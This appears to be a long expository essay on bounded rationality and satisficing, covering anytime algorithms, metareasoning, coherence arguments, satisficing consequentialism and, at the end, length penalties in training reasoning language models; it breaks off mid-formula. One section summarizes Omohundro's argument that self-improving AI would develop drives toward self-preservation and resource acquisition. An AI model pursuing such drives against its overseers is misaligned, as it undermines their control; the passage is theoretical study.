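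If the deadline is uncertain, the best program may run several procedures in sequence. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A rough procedure takes one second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, while a careful one takes six seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9. The rough one alone scores 0.45 on average and the careful one alone scores 0.36. Running the rough one first and then the careful one scores 0.57, because the machine can use the rough answer if the deadline comes before the careful one is finished.

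Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and must direct each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. They gave it forty procedures whose accuracy rose with running time as 1 − e^(−0.9t). At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the machine performed best, the optimal sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

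This approach moves the optimization from the agent to its designer, as with the three questions about heart attack patients. The definition sets a standard that some program is certain to meet, unlike the standard of perfect action. It doesn't specify how the program decides, so if a threshold and a deadline do better on a given machine than anything more elaborate, the bounded-optimal agent is a satisficer.

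In *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (2011), Carlin and Zilberstein, unlike Gigerenzer and Todd, preferred to define bounded rationality as constrained optimization. They thought other definitions were of little interest without some constraint on the quality of decisions.

The designer still has to describe the situations the machine will face and say what counts as success. Russell and Subramanian proved that a program assembled from procedures learned by experience will probably be close to the best one. If each procedure is within 0.02 of the best of its kind and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the program falls short of the best one by at most 0.04. This guarantee assumes that future problems resemble those the machine learned from. It doesn't hold when a program tuned perfectly to problems with k = 1 is given one with k = 0.1.

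Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding to yield many general results, so they also defined a looser version that accepts programs that are good enough. A program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on large enough problems as any other program on the original machine. Computer scientists routinely ignore such factors when they compare algorithms.

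### How hard it is to control thinking well

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, formulated the problem of when to think in general terms. Lin's examples include a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At every step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or does nothing and thinks. Doing nothing has consequences, since the storm keeps coming and thinking drains the rover's battery. The right choice depends on both the state of the world and how far the planning program has got, so Lin treated each combination of the two as a single state in a larger planning problem.

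Solving the larger problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one, so its solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of the time the planner needs. If that power were two, an agent with a million steps of planning to do could need a trillion steps to decide how much of it to do, even though theorists usually consider a polynomial bound good news. Lin called optimal control of thinking "utterly impractical" and gave two further reasons. The agent may have to run its planner to the end just to set up the larger problem, which leaves no planning to control. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress.

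The problem can be harder still when an agent has several things to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), showed that dividing time among anytime algorithms working on different problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Dean and Boddy's robot could divide its time quickly because its returns always diminished. If each problem instead yields nothing until the agent has spent a certain amount of time on it, the agent has to find the most valuable set of problems it can finish before the deadline. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker tries to pack the most valuable load a bag will hold. Conitzer and Sandholm also found that choosing a limited number of computations or observations to work out the state of the world can be even harder.

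Lin therefore turned to approximations and tested a one-step controller in simulated worlds, each a 100-by-100 grid with winds that push the agent. In the first world, the agent stays put while it thinks, and its starting plan had an expected cost about ten times that of the best plan. The controller beat every simple rule Lin tried there, including thinking for a fixed number of steps at the start and thinking at random with a fixed probability. Some settings of those rules did fairly well, but the right settings changed with the costs of thinking and acting, and the rules gave no way to predict them.

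In another world, the wind moves the agent while it thinks, usually away from its goal. Thinking for one to three steps at the start and never again was nearly optimal. The one-step controller did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried it into unfamiliar squares, where it had to think again and so drifted further. On average, it did worse than the agent with a small fixed allowance for thinking.

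Lin also tried looking several steps ahead, but the controller performed poorly because errors in its predictions built up. Svegliato and colleagues got the opposite result with their tours. A likely reason is that they had to extrapolate only one curve, whereas Lin's controller had to predict how its estimates for several actions would change. Looking further ahead helps an agent only if it can forecast its own progress reasonably well.

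### The same idea applied to people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths brought bounded optimality into the study of the mind in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). In their method, a researcher first states the problem a person has to solve, then makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take. The researcher then derives the strategy that best balances results and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. A habit that looks like a mistake by the standard of perfect reasoning may be a good use of limited time.

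The theory doesn't require anyone to calculate the best strategy, since evolution or practice could have led people to it. This partly answers Gigerenzer and Todd, though it works less well for a one-off decision like Darwin's.

Another objection is that the researcher can choose costs to fit the behaviour, just as some cost per look would justify almost any threshold the shopper used. To test the theory, the researcher has to measure the cost separately or change the conditions and predict the effect. For example, if a good answer became worth twice as much and nothing else changed, a person with the profile 1 − e⁻ᵗ who already found it worth thinking should think about 0.7 units longer. A person who kept a fixed standard of quality wouldn't think any longer.

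## The hospital that may not waste a dollar

A ban on waste is harder for an agent to satisfy when one budget has to serve many purposes. A robot with one car to paint wastes energy only if it could have painted that car with less, but a hospital can run each department as cheaply as possible and still waste money, because the same money might have saved more lives in another department. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a hospital to argue that an agent that eliminates all such waste will act as though it were maximizing something.

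Yudkowsky borrows his hospital administrator, Robert, from an experiment in the 2000 paper *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries. Most participants got angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that better equipment presumably saves lives too. In his version, Robert has $100 million and a long list of options. Johnny's transplant would save one life for $1 million. A dialysis machine would save three for $100,000, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically would save about a hundred for $10,000.

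Yudkowsky assumes that Robert cares only about the number of lives he saves and doesn't value money at all. Suppose Robert pays $1 million for a programme that saves one life and refuses to pay $1 million for another that would save ten. By moving the money, he could save nine more people at no extra cost.

### One price for every life

Suppose four programmes cost $1 million each and would save ten, six, three and one lives. With $3 million, Robert should fund the first three and save 19 people. An observer could then describe him as willing to pay $500,000 for a life, or any other price between the third programme's cost of about $333,000 per life and the fourth's $1 million. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert needn't have a price in mind. He may think it taboo to name one, and just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else.

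The price reflects what a dollar could do elsewhere in the hospital, so it changes with the budget. With $4 million, Robert would fund the fourth programme too, and an observer would conclude that he pays at least $1 million for a life.

A frugal satisficer also puts a price on each life, in effect. If Robert only has to save 16 people and must do it at the lowest cost, he funds the first two programmes for $2 million and leaves the third million in the bank, although it would save three more people. He would make the same choice if he valued each life at any fixed amount between about $167,000 and $333,000.

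The hospital may no longer have a single price for saving a life if each department has its own target. Suppose the transplant unit has to save one person and the infection unit has to save ten, and each spends $1 million, the least it can. If another $1 million would let the infection unit save ten more, the hospital is paying ten times as much to save a life in the transplant unit as it would in the infection unit. It has wasted $1 million if its goal is to save as many people as possible, but nothing if its goal is only for both units to meet their targets.

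### Weights on a frontier

Yudkowsky allows that Robert might not value all lives equally. If he counts one ten-year-old as worth five seventy-year-olds, he no longer tries to save the most people, but a ban on waste still constrains him. Suppose he moves some money so that two more children live and eight more older patients die, and later moves other money so that two fewer children live and five fewer older patients die. The hospital then saves as many children as before, but three more older patients have died. The first move makes sense only if a child is worth at least four older patients, and the second only if a child is worth at most two and a half.

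Robert's two moves together are "dominated", which means that another available course is better in some respect he cares about and worse in none. To see why avoiding dominated choices leads to fixed weights, let a be the number of children he saves and b the number of older patients. Suppose his budget allows any combination with

a² + b² ≤ 100².

On a graph, the undominated combinations form a quarter of a circle, which economists would call the frontier. If Robert saves 60 children and 80 older patients, he is at a point on this curve, and the straight line that touches the curve there is

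3a + 4b = 500.

Every other combination he can afford lies below the line, so it scores less than 500. Robert's choice therefore maximizes 3a + 4b, just as it would if he gave each child a weight of 3 and each older patient a weight of 4. Any other point on the frontier would give a different pair of weights.

This works whenever the set of affordable combinations is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It can fail when there are only a few options. Suppose Robert has to choose one of three programmes, which would save 100 children, 100 older patients, or 45 of each. The third isn't dominated, because each of the others saves nobody in one of the groups. But if a child has weight w and an older patient has weight 1 − w, the third programme scores 45 and the better of the other two scores at least 50, so no weights would lead Robert to choose the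 third.

Robert could toss a coin between the first two programmes and save 50 of each group on average, which fills the gap in the frontier. But however the coin landed, one group would get nothing. If he objects to that, he can choose the third programme without wasting anything. We could still describe him as a maximizer, for example of the number saved in whichever group does worse, but he has no fixed exchange rate between the groups.

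When programmes are large, Robert's best choices may not fit any single price per life, even if he counts everyone equally. Suppose he has $10 million. One programme costs $6 million and saves 60 people, and two others cost $5 million each and save 45 people each. He does best to fund the two smaller ones, which together save 90 people. He then pays about $111,000 per life while refusing to save lives at $100,000 each. Plan D in the earlier table was a similar exception, because no penalty per unit could make it the best choice.

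Yudkowsky accepts that the price rule holds only for options that are small compared with the budget, but for those it is very nearly exact. Suppose Robert has $100 million, no programme costs more than $100,000, and he funds them in order of lives saved per dollar until he can't afford the next. If the next one would save lives at $500,000 each, no other way of spending the budget could save more than another 0.2 lives on average.

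### Adding uncertainty

So far Robert has known what each programme would achieve. Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox to show that an agent should also weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the player must first win a coin toss or get nothing.

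Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble. If he won the toss, he would pay another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million. He would then have the prize he started with and be two cents poorer. Sally, the satisficer on the game show, had a related problem, because before the toss she wanted to refuse a prize she would accept after it.

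Writers on AI call these coherence arguments. The conclusion is that an agent whose choices, taken together, are not dominated will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky says his examples aren't proofs and refers readers to mathematical results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### Omohundro's efficiency drive

In the 2007 talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines able to rewrite themselves would remove this kind of waste on their own. He defined a "vulnerability" as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. One example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving in circles. Another is a bird Omohundro saw attack its own reflection in a car bumper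 every day for a month.

Evolution would correct the bird's mistake only if birds often met shiny bumpers and those that attacked the bumpers had fewer offspring. A self-improving machine could look for its vulnerabilities before anything went wrong, and it would have a reason to fix each one it found. Omohundro therefore expected machines of very different designs to become the rational agents of economic theory.

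Omohundro predicted that such machines would have four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he called them drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The efficiency drive leads a machine to get more out of the resources it already has. He illustrated it with a body that has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, until a little more room would be equally useful to either. Dean and Boddy's robot divided its time between two images in the same way. Omohundro thought a machine would apply this principle to its memory, code and hardware.

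His argument assumes that the machine could achieve more of its goal with more resources. An agent that only has to paint one car has no use for the energy it saves, so it has no efficiency drive until a designer tells it to be frugal. It would then have a reason to improve itself, though often a weak one. If painting a car takes 4 units of energy, and the agent could rewrite its code to use a tenth less, it would save 0.4 units per car. If the rewrite took 20 units, the agent would recover that energy only after painting 50 cars.

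Omohundro doubted that designers could solve the problem by building limits on resource use into a machine's goals, because the machine would still have an incentive to acquire more resources. This seems right for a machine with an open-ended goal and a limited budget, since a larger budget would let it achieve more. But a resource minimizer that has reached its threshold gains nothing from a larger budget.

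### An agent that can't compare everything

Critics have attacked the step from avoiding waste to maximizing expected utility. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives its maximization from four assumptions about an agent's preferences, none of which is about waste. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

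Suppose two directors run the hospital, and the hospital prefers one programme to another only if both directors do. One director counts a child as worth five older patients, and the other counts everyone equally. Programme A would save ten children and programme B would save 25 older patients. The first director prefers A and the second prefers B, so the hospital has no preference. It isn't indifferent, because one extra life saved by B would then make it prefer B, and the directors would still disagree if B saved 26.

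If the directors toss a coin whenever they disagree, they could lose lives without gaining anything in return. One toss might take them from A to B, and a second from B to a worse version of A that saves only nine children, when both directors would rather have kept the original A.

In 2023, a critic of coherence arguments proposed that an agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the directors would refuse its worse version and keep B. They didn't prefer the worse version to B, so refusing it doesn't go against their preferences. The critic showed that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what choices it will face, and it can work backwards from the last one. Such an agent avoids dominated choices even though its incomplete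 preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

One defender of coherence arguments replied that a trader could swap the agent's goods in whatever direction completed a losing cycle, since an agent with no preference wouldn't object. The rule blocks this because the agent refuses the swap that would complete the cycle. The defender also asked how the example differed from a rock, which avoids dominated choices only because it has no preferences. The critic answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent to everything, which would make its preferences complete. The directors do have preferences, since both want to save more people.

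Another reader suggested that an agent following the rule behaves roughly as if it had picked a set of weights at random and stuck to them. This seems a fair description of the hospital. Once its directors have given up eight older patients to save two children, they can't later give up two children to save five older patients, because the two trades together would lose three older patients and save no additional children.

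The condition that the agent knows its choices in advance is hard for a hospital to meet. Suppose the directors have to choose between A and B in January, and in February between another programme like A and one like B that saves 26 older patients. If the coin gives them B in January and A in February, they save ten children and 25 older patients. With A first and B second, they would have saved ten children and 26 older patients. Directors who knew in January what February would bring could avoid this loss. If they didn't know, the critic would blame their ignorance rather than their preferences. But a hospital with fixed weights would avoid the loss without foresight, which is a good practical reason to have fixed weights, even if rationality doesn't require them.

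### How much waste is worth removing

Removing waste also takes work. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that advanced AI systems probably won't remove all of it. He notes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member has them. Two of three members may prefer X to Y, a different two may prefer Y to Z, and a third pair may prefer Z to X. These companies survive in very competitive markets, presumably because the fault rarely costs them much or because voting has other advantages.

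Inconsistent preferences harm an agent only if it meets situations that expose them. Fixing them takes effort that could go into other improvements, and following expected utility theory exactly would require an impossible amount of computation if the agent distinguished finely between states of the world. Bales thinks competition may push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility without making them do so perfectly. Grace (2021) had also described coherence as a force on advanced AI, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She was replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had disputed that coherence arguments imply goal-directed behaviour.

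A frugal hospital would also count the cost of its audits, so it would tolerate some inconsistency in its spending, just as the shopper stopped before finding the best offer.

### Describing a maximizer and searching like one

Robert could spend his budget almost perfectly without searching as a maximizer is supposed to. Suppose he knows from experience that $500,000 per life is about the right price. He can consider proposals in the order they arrive and fund each one that costs no more than that per life saved, without comparing it to any other. This is Simon's procedure with a threshold for lives saved per dollar, and like the shopper's threshold, it can produce the choices of a maximizer. If the money runs out before the end of the year, he can lower the price next year, and if some is left over, he can raise it.

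Robert's coherence also concerns only the proposals he has received. The argument doesn't establish how hard he should look for better ones. He could go through a hundred proposals without wasting a dollar and never ask whether a nurse has a cheaper idea. If the hospital counts every undiscovered saving as waste, it makes a much stronger demand, because it requires an open-ended search.

We may also learn very little from calling an agent a "maximizer". Bales points out that we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility if we are free to choose the utility function. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. He ends up with the same apple and three cents less, but he is still maximizing utility if he values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the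 third. We can call his trades wasteful only after deciding what he is trying to get. Yudkowsky did this in Robert's case by stipulating that Robert wanted to save lives.

The argument largely doesn't apply to a satisficer with one fixed task, because it makes only one choice, which can't conflict with any other. If it uses 9 units of energy where 4 would do, it loses nothing it values unless its designer has told it to value energy.

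Once the designer has done so, the argument applies within the task if the agent has to save more than one resource. Suppose the robot uses an extra litre of paint on the doors to save 2 kilowatt-hours, and an extra 5 kilowatt-hours on the roof to save a litre of paint. If it reversed both decisions, it would use the same amount of paint and 3 fewer kilowatt-hours. To avoid such waste, it needs a consistent exchange rate between paint and energy, and we can describe it as minimizing a single weighted total of the two.

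## The donor whose duty stops at a fixed effort

Robert's budget existed to save lives, so he only had to decide where to spend it. People who give away their own money also have to decide how much to give. The usual form of consequentialism, the moral theory that judges acts by their outcomes, permits only the act with the best outcome. Seeing a film or buying a spare pair of shoes is then wrong whenever the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Critics say this asks too much of people, a complaint known as the demandingness objection.

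In 1984, Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, which permits any act whose outcome is good enough, to answer the objection. The same year, Philip Pettit discussed a version closer to Simon's rule, in which the agent takes roughly the first option above a threshold.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka contrasts two senses of "good enough", an absolute threshold and a comparative one, which requires a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent can make. Suppose a village's welfare is at 40, the absolute threshold is 50, and the most a donor can do is raise it to 48. The absolute rule requires her to do all she can, as maximizing would, while a comparative rule set at 75% requires an improvement of 6. If the village is already at 60 and she could raise it to 68, the absolute rule requires nothing, but the comparative rule still requires an improvement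 of 6.

### Doing less good for no reason

The standard objection to both versions is that they let people prevent good for no reason. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, retells a case by the philosopher Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in the way. Both options save the ten, but shooting Bob kills one person, which makes it about 90% as good. A satisficer who accepts 90% of the best outcome therefore has to permit the murder. Raising the standard to 95% rules it out here, but not if the trolley carries a hundred people.

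Maximizing consequentialism also seems to allow some murders, such as a surgeon secretly killing one person and using the organs to save five. Slater points out that maximizers can at least reply that the killing has the best consequences. But the satisficer permits Bob's murder even though a better option was available by the satisficer's own standard.

In 2006, Ben Bradley called this fault the "gratuitous prevention of goodness" and found it in one version of satisficing after another. If the threshold is saving one person and a hundred will survive as long as nobody interferes, the rule permits an agent to interfere so that only one survives.

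Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, traces the trouble to a mismatch between how good an outcome is and how burdensome it is to bring about, which makes a threshold on the outcome a poor way to limit the burden. Suppose that with 10 units of effort a donor can save either 1 person or 100. A threshold of 1 person saved permits either. A threshold of 100 rightly requires her to save the 100, but it would also require her to spend 10,000 units of effort to save 100 people when she could save 99 with 10.

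### A ceiling on effort

Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, puts the limit on the burden itself. He sets a ceiling X on the effort morality can demand. An act is permissible if no alternative within that ceiling does more good, and no alternative that takes the same effort as the act, or less, does more good either. If e(x) is the effort an option takes and g(x) the good it does, x is permissible when

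g(x) ≥ g(y) for every option y with e(y) ≤ max(X, e(x)).

The table applies the rule to a donor with four options.

| Option | Effort | People saved | Threshold of 1 person | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Give to charity A | 10 | 1 | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Give to charity B | 10 | 100 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
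| Take a second job and give more to B | 30 | 150 | permissible | permissible | permissible |

If the ceiling is 10, the donor has to save at least 100 people. If it is 5, she may give nothing, but if she chooses to spend 10 units anyway, she has to save 100 people with them. Taking the second job is supererogatory (good but beyond her duty) in both cases.

Chappell calls this structure "Constrained Maximizing". Satisficing sets the limit on effort, and the donor then maximizes within it. She is more like the maximizer with a resource cap than Simon's house seller, who could take any offer above his aspiration level. But she has no reason to use up her effort for its own sake, so if she can get the best result with 6 units, she may stop there.

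Fixing the effort and maximizing the outcome is a different theory from fixing the outcome and minimizing the effort, although the two can agree, as they did for the agent painting a car. If each unit of effort saves ten people, a ceiling of 10 units and a target of 100 lives require the same of a donor. If each unit saves only two, the donor with the ceiling spends 10 units and saves 20 people, but the donor with the target has to spend 50. If each unit saves fifty, the ceiling requires the donor to save 500 people, but the target lets the donor stop after 2 units and leave 400 of them unsaved. The ceiling is clearly better for someone who wants morality to require less when each unit of effort saves few people, and still rule out waste when it saves many.

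### Why willpower, and how much of it

Chappell uses "effort" to mean willpower, like that needed to get yourself to the gym, rather than the physical work of lifting weights. He compares two people who could save many lives with the same share of their savings. One would have to decide to donate it, which she has never considered doing. The other set up the transfer while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and only has to leave it alone. Asking the first person to donate seems more demanding. Similarly, regular exercise can be good for a lazy person and still feel like a burden.

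Chappell also uses an observation by the philosopher David Sobel. If demandingness depended on how much people lose, a morality that let the rich keep their money would be very demanding on the poor, who lose far more by it. We don't usually describe it that way, and Chappell thinks this is because such a morality doesn't require the poor to do anything difficult.

Chappell sets the ceiling, X, using a theory of blame on which people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. X is the amount of willpower a particular person must be ready to exert at a particular time to count as adequately concerned. If a selfish man needs 40 units to treat others decently, his ceiling is at least 40. If he later becomes kinder and needs only 10, the ceiling falls to match. Bad people therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that decency is hard for them. Someone who wants to prevent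 good out of malice has no excuse either, because his ceiling rises to cover the effort of restraining himself.

Chappell thinks we have most reason to maximize, and offers his ceiling on effort only as an account of what we can do without deserving blame.

Requiring the donor to do the most good possible within the effort ceiling can still rule out personal projects. If training for a marathon takes 10 units of willpower and the donor could have saved 100 people with them, training is wrong. Chappell considers this the most serious objection to his view and only sketches a reply. He suggests that skipping one run for the sake of others may be easy, but a lifelong policy of never putting effort into anything else would be very hard, and that hidden burden may count. This reply fits awkwardly with a rule that compares single acts. He also accepts that anyone who would find it just as easy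 to direct all their effort to moral ends ought to do so.

He is equally firm about Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers. Adam will be devastated for life if the friend dies, but choosing the strangers takes no great effort now. Chappell says Adam must save the five if that is the best act. A reader who finds this too harsh could count lost welfare as well as willpower, but would then have to say how to weigh one against the other.

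### Too strict about small differences

Simple versions of the effort limit leave out the demand for efficiency, and a case by Joe Horton shows why Chappell includes it. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, or you can lose your arms saving either one child or both. Most people think you may do nothing. But if you are going to lose your arms anyway, it seems wrong to save only one child, and under Chappell's rule it is wrong.

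In an earlier article, Slater objected that the same demand rules out innocent behaviour. Suppose you have no duty to take your mother out on Mother's Day. You could stay at home, take her to your favourite restaurant, or take her to hers, which would make the two of you slightly happier in total. If both restaurants take the same effort, Chappell's rule permits staying at home but forbids taking her to your favourite.

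Weber gives the objection again with a donor who gives all her savings to medical research because her mother worked on the disease, although giving to a hunger charity would do slightly more good. Her gift goes far beyond her duty, yet under the rule it is wrong if both gifts are equally burdensome. A defender could say that her attachment makes the research charity a little easier to choose, so the burdens aren't equal. Her gift would then be permissible, but so would a man's choice to save two people from a fire instead of three because he doesn't much like the third.

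Slater allows that a committed defender might call the restaurant a minor wrong that perhaps deserves no criticism. Chappell can't easily give this answer, because he explains wrongness in terms of blame. He would have to say that you deserve at least a little blame for the restaurant and none for staying at home.

### Too lenient about small savings

Slater's later objection is more damaging. He gives a recipe for cases in which all three options come out as permissible:

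- do nothing, when the situation doesn't require any effort
- spend 5 units of effort and do 10 units of good
- spend slightly more than 5 and do 10,000 units of good.

The middle option passes because nothing else does more good for 5 units or less. In the donor's table, charity A would become permissible under a ceiling of 5 if giving to it took 9.9 units of effort instead of 10. She would then be permitted to let 99 people die to save a tenth of a unit of effort. A resource minimizer with a threshold of one person would be required to make the same choice.

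Chappell says it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He expects the ceiling on effort to rule this out by varying with the circumstances. It does so in the original trolley case, where we would blame anyone who wouldn't make the effort to push the sandbag. Slater therefore takes Horton's case, in which no effort is required, and changes it so that saving both children also means catching the second child's cold, which makes it very slightly harder. The rule then permits you to lose your arms saving one child and leave the other to die. The easier option in such a case could also include a murder.

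One of several repairs Slater tries on Chappell's behalf is to compare each act with others that take *roughly* the same effort. Suppose any gift from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard to the donor, but £100 feels noticeably harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, each further penny does a tiny bit of good, and £100 saves two children. If the donor has to compare gifts of similar difficulty only once, she isn't allowed to stop at £50 but is allowed to stop at £99, even though one more pound would save another child. If she has to repeat the comparison after every increase, she may have to keep giving more without limit, which makes the theory as demanding as the one it was meant to replace.

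Another repair forbids her to pass up an option that does *significantly* more good for similar effort. If significance is measured as a proportion of the total good, Bob's death may not count as significant when the trolley carries a thousand people. If one life is always significant, a donor who has given part of her salary must keep adding a few dollars for as long as that will save someone. She would not have this duty if she had done only the bare minimum, which the theory still permits.

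Slater finds a ratio more promising. The donor would have to choose a harder option whenever the extra good, divided by the extra effort, is high enough. This forbids letting a child die to avoid a cold, but may allow the donor to support a slightly less effective charity she cares about. Weber also replaces the ceiling with a ratio between good and burden, arguing that there is no absolute limit to the burdens morality can impose.

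A ratio brings back a different kind of maximizing. Suppose the donor has to accept any harder option that saves more than one extra person per unit of extra effort, and suppose this applies even when she would otherwise do nothing. The least she may do is then the option with the highest value of

people saved − units of effort,

which is a resource price. In the donor's table, giving to B scores 90 and taking the second job scores 120, so the job becomes compulsory. The ceiling of 10 had protected her from that. If each further 20 units of effort saved another 50 people, her duty would continue to grow until the opportunities ran out.

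Slater's own objection to the ratio concerns a woman who hates Bob. She can reach either the gun or the sandbag only by a dangerous path on which she will lose her legs, so she is permitted to do nothing. The two paths are equally dangerous, but walking to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower because she longs to shoot Bob. The extra good of sparing him, divided by that extra effort, can be too small to require her to choose the sandbag, so the theory permits her to kill him. Chappell's answer to malice doesn't clearly help, since even an adequately concerned person wouldn't have to give up her legs. We could measure effort by what a typical person would find hard, but the view was appealing because it considered how hard the act is for the actual agent. Measuring her loss of welfare instead of her willpower looks like a better reply to this case, because her hatred would then matter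 only as far as sparing Bob made her worse off.

### Stopping when it saves nothing

Chappell's donor stops because going on would take too much effort. There is a separate dispute, which extends beyond morality, about whether anyone can reasonably stop when going on takes no effort. An instrumental satisficer settles for less in one respect to gain something in another, such as time, while a genuine satisficer would settle for less even if she gained nothing by it.

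In *We Are Optimizers*, Goh argues that genuine satisficing is never rational. He imagines Moe, who has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. All five are available at once, every buyer will pay, and Moe cares only about the price. If he takes the fourth offer, he needs a reason. The price can't be the reason, Goh argues, because what makes the fourth offer better than the third also makes the fifth better than the fourth. Friendship with the fourth buyer could be the reason, but if it is worth as much to Moe as the money he gives up, the fourth offer is the best one.

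Goh treats a holiday described by the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in the same way. She was on the Italian Riviera and turned down an offer to go to Rome, where she would have been happier. Goh supposes that she has seven days left, that a day is worth 12 in Rome and 10 on the Riviera, and that the journey takes a day and subtracts 2 for the hassle. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. Because Goh picked the numbers, the calculation shows only that her choice could have been optimal. He admits that whether someone satisfices or optimizes depends on how we interpret her thinking, which makes it hard for any example to count against his view.

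In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) agrees that most supposed defences of satisficing defend something else. They describe a person who wants the best but gives up some of it for another consideration, such as her family or someone's rights. He calls this "motivated submaximization", and Chappell's donor fits it. Tucker's own satisficer knows how all her options rank and takes a lesser one because good enough is all she ultimately wants.

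Tucker defends her by distinguishing two things a reason can do. The pain of an operation *requires* you to refuse it unless something outweighs the pain. The pleasure of a snack may only *justify* eating it, so you can also leave it without an excuse. Tucker suggests that an option's goodness both requires and justifies choosing it until the option is good enough, and that any further goodness only justifies. Someone choosing between 9 million units of well-being and 9 million and one may then take the smaller amount. Her reason is the 9 million units, which would also have been a reason to take the larger amount.

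This is a direct reply to Goh, who assumes that a better price always requires Moe to prefer it. If Tucker is right, price can rule out the third offer and count in favor of the fifth without requiring Moe to choose it. But Tucker shows only that this position is coherent. He says he has no positive argument for it and calls the result a stalemate. The position also seems much more plausible for a person's own comfort than for the donor's choice, because the 99 people she could save at no extra effort have a complaint against her that nobody has against someone who skips a snack.

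Tenenbaum (2015), in *Acting and satisficing*, agrees with Goh about simple choices, such as a seller's choice between two simultaneous offers, but defends satisficing for long projects with vague goals. Tenenbaum sets aside the moral version of satisficing.

Tenenbaum's example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her preparation. If she reasons like this every time, she will never be ready, and she wouldn't give up the marathon for any amount of singing. Yet no particular second of singing would be the mistake. She can't just sing for as long as the marathon allows, because there is no last harmless second, or none she could identify, so she has to do enough of each. Tenenbaum concludes that even a perfectly rational agent with unlimited powers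 of calculation would satisfice here.

A maximizer could reply that each second of training has a small value even if Mary can't notice it. Suppose she needs 200 hours of training, and running the marathon is worth as much to her as 1,000 hours of singing. Each second of training is then worth five seconds of singing on average, so she should train. This works if Mary has such an exchange rate, but Tenenbaum denies that rationality requires one. Someone could keep asking her to choose between hypothetical amounts of singing and training until her answers formed a complete ranking, but Tenenbaum doubts that they would reflect anything significant about what she wants. Mary may have no single quantity to maximize, just as the two hospital directors had no agreed rate for trading children against older patients.

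## Language models trained to reason in fewer tokens

Mary may have no single quantity to maximize, but a developer who trains a language model with rewards has to specify one. Many developers now include the length of the model's reasoning in that quantity.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model works through a problem in a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Every token takes computing time, so long traces are slow and expensive. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer then earns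 the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), one such model reasoned for more than a page when asked what 1+1 was.

### A price, a target and a cap

Let n be the number of tokens in an answer, including the trace, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The simplest way to reward brevity, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes out, is

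reward = c(1 − γn).

This is a resource price of γ per token, charged only on correct answers.

Two designs from early 2025 set the price by comparing answers to the same problem. In the one that the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used, each answer gets a length score of

0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest),

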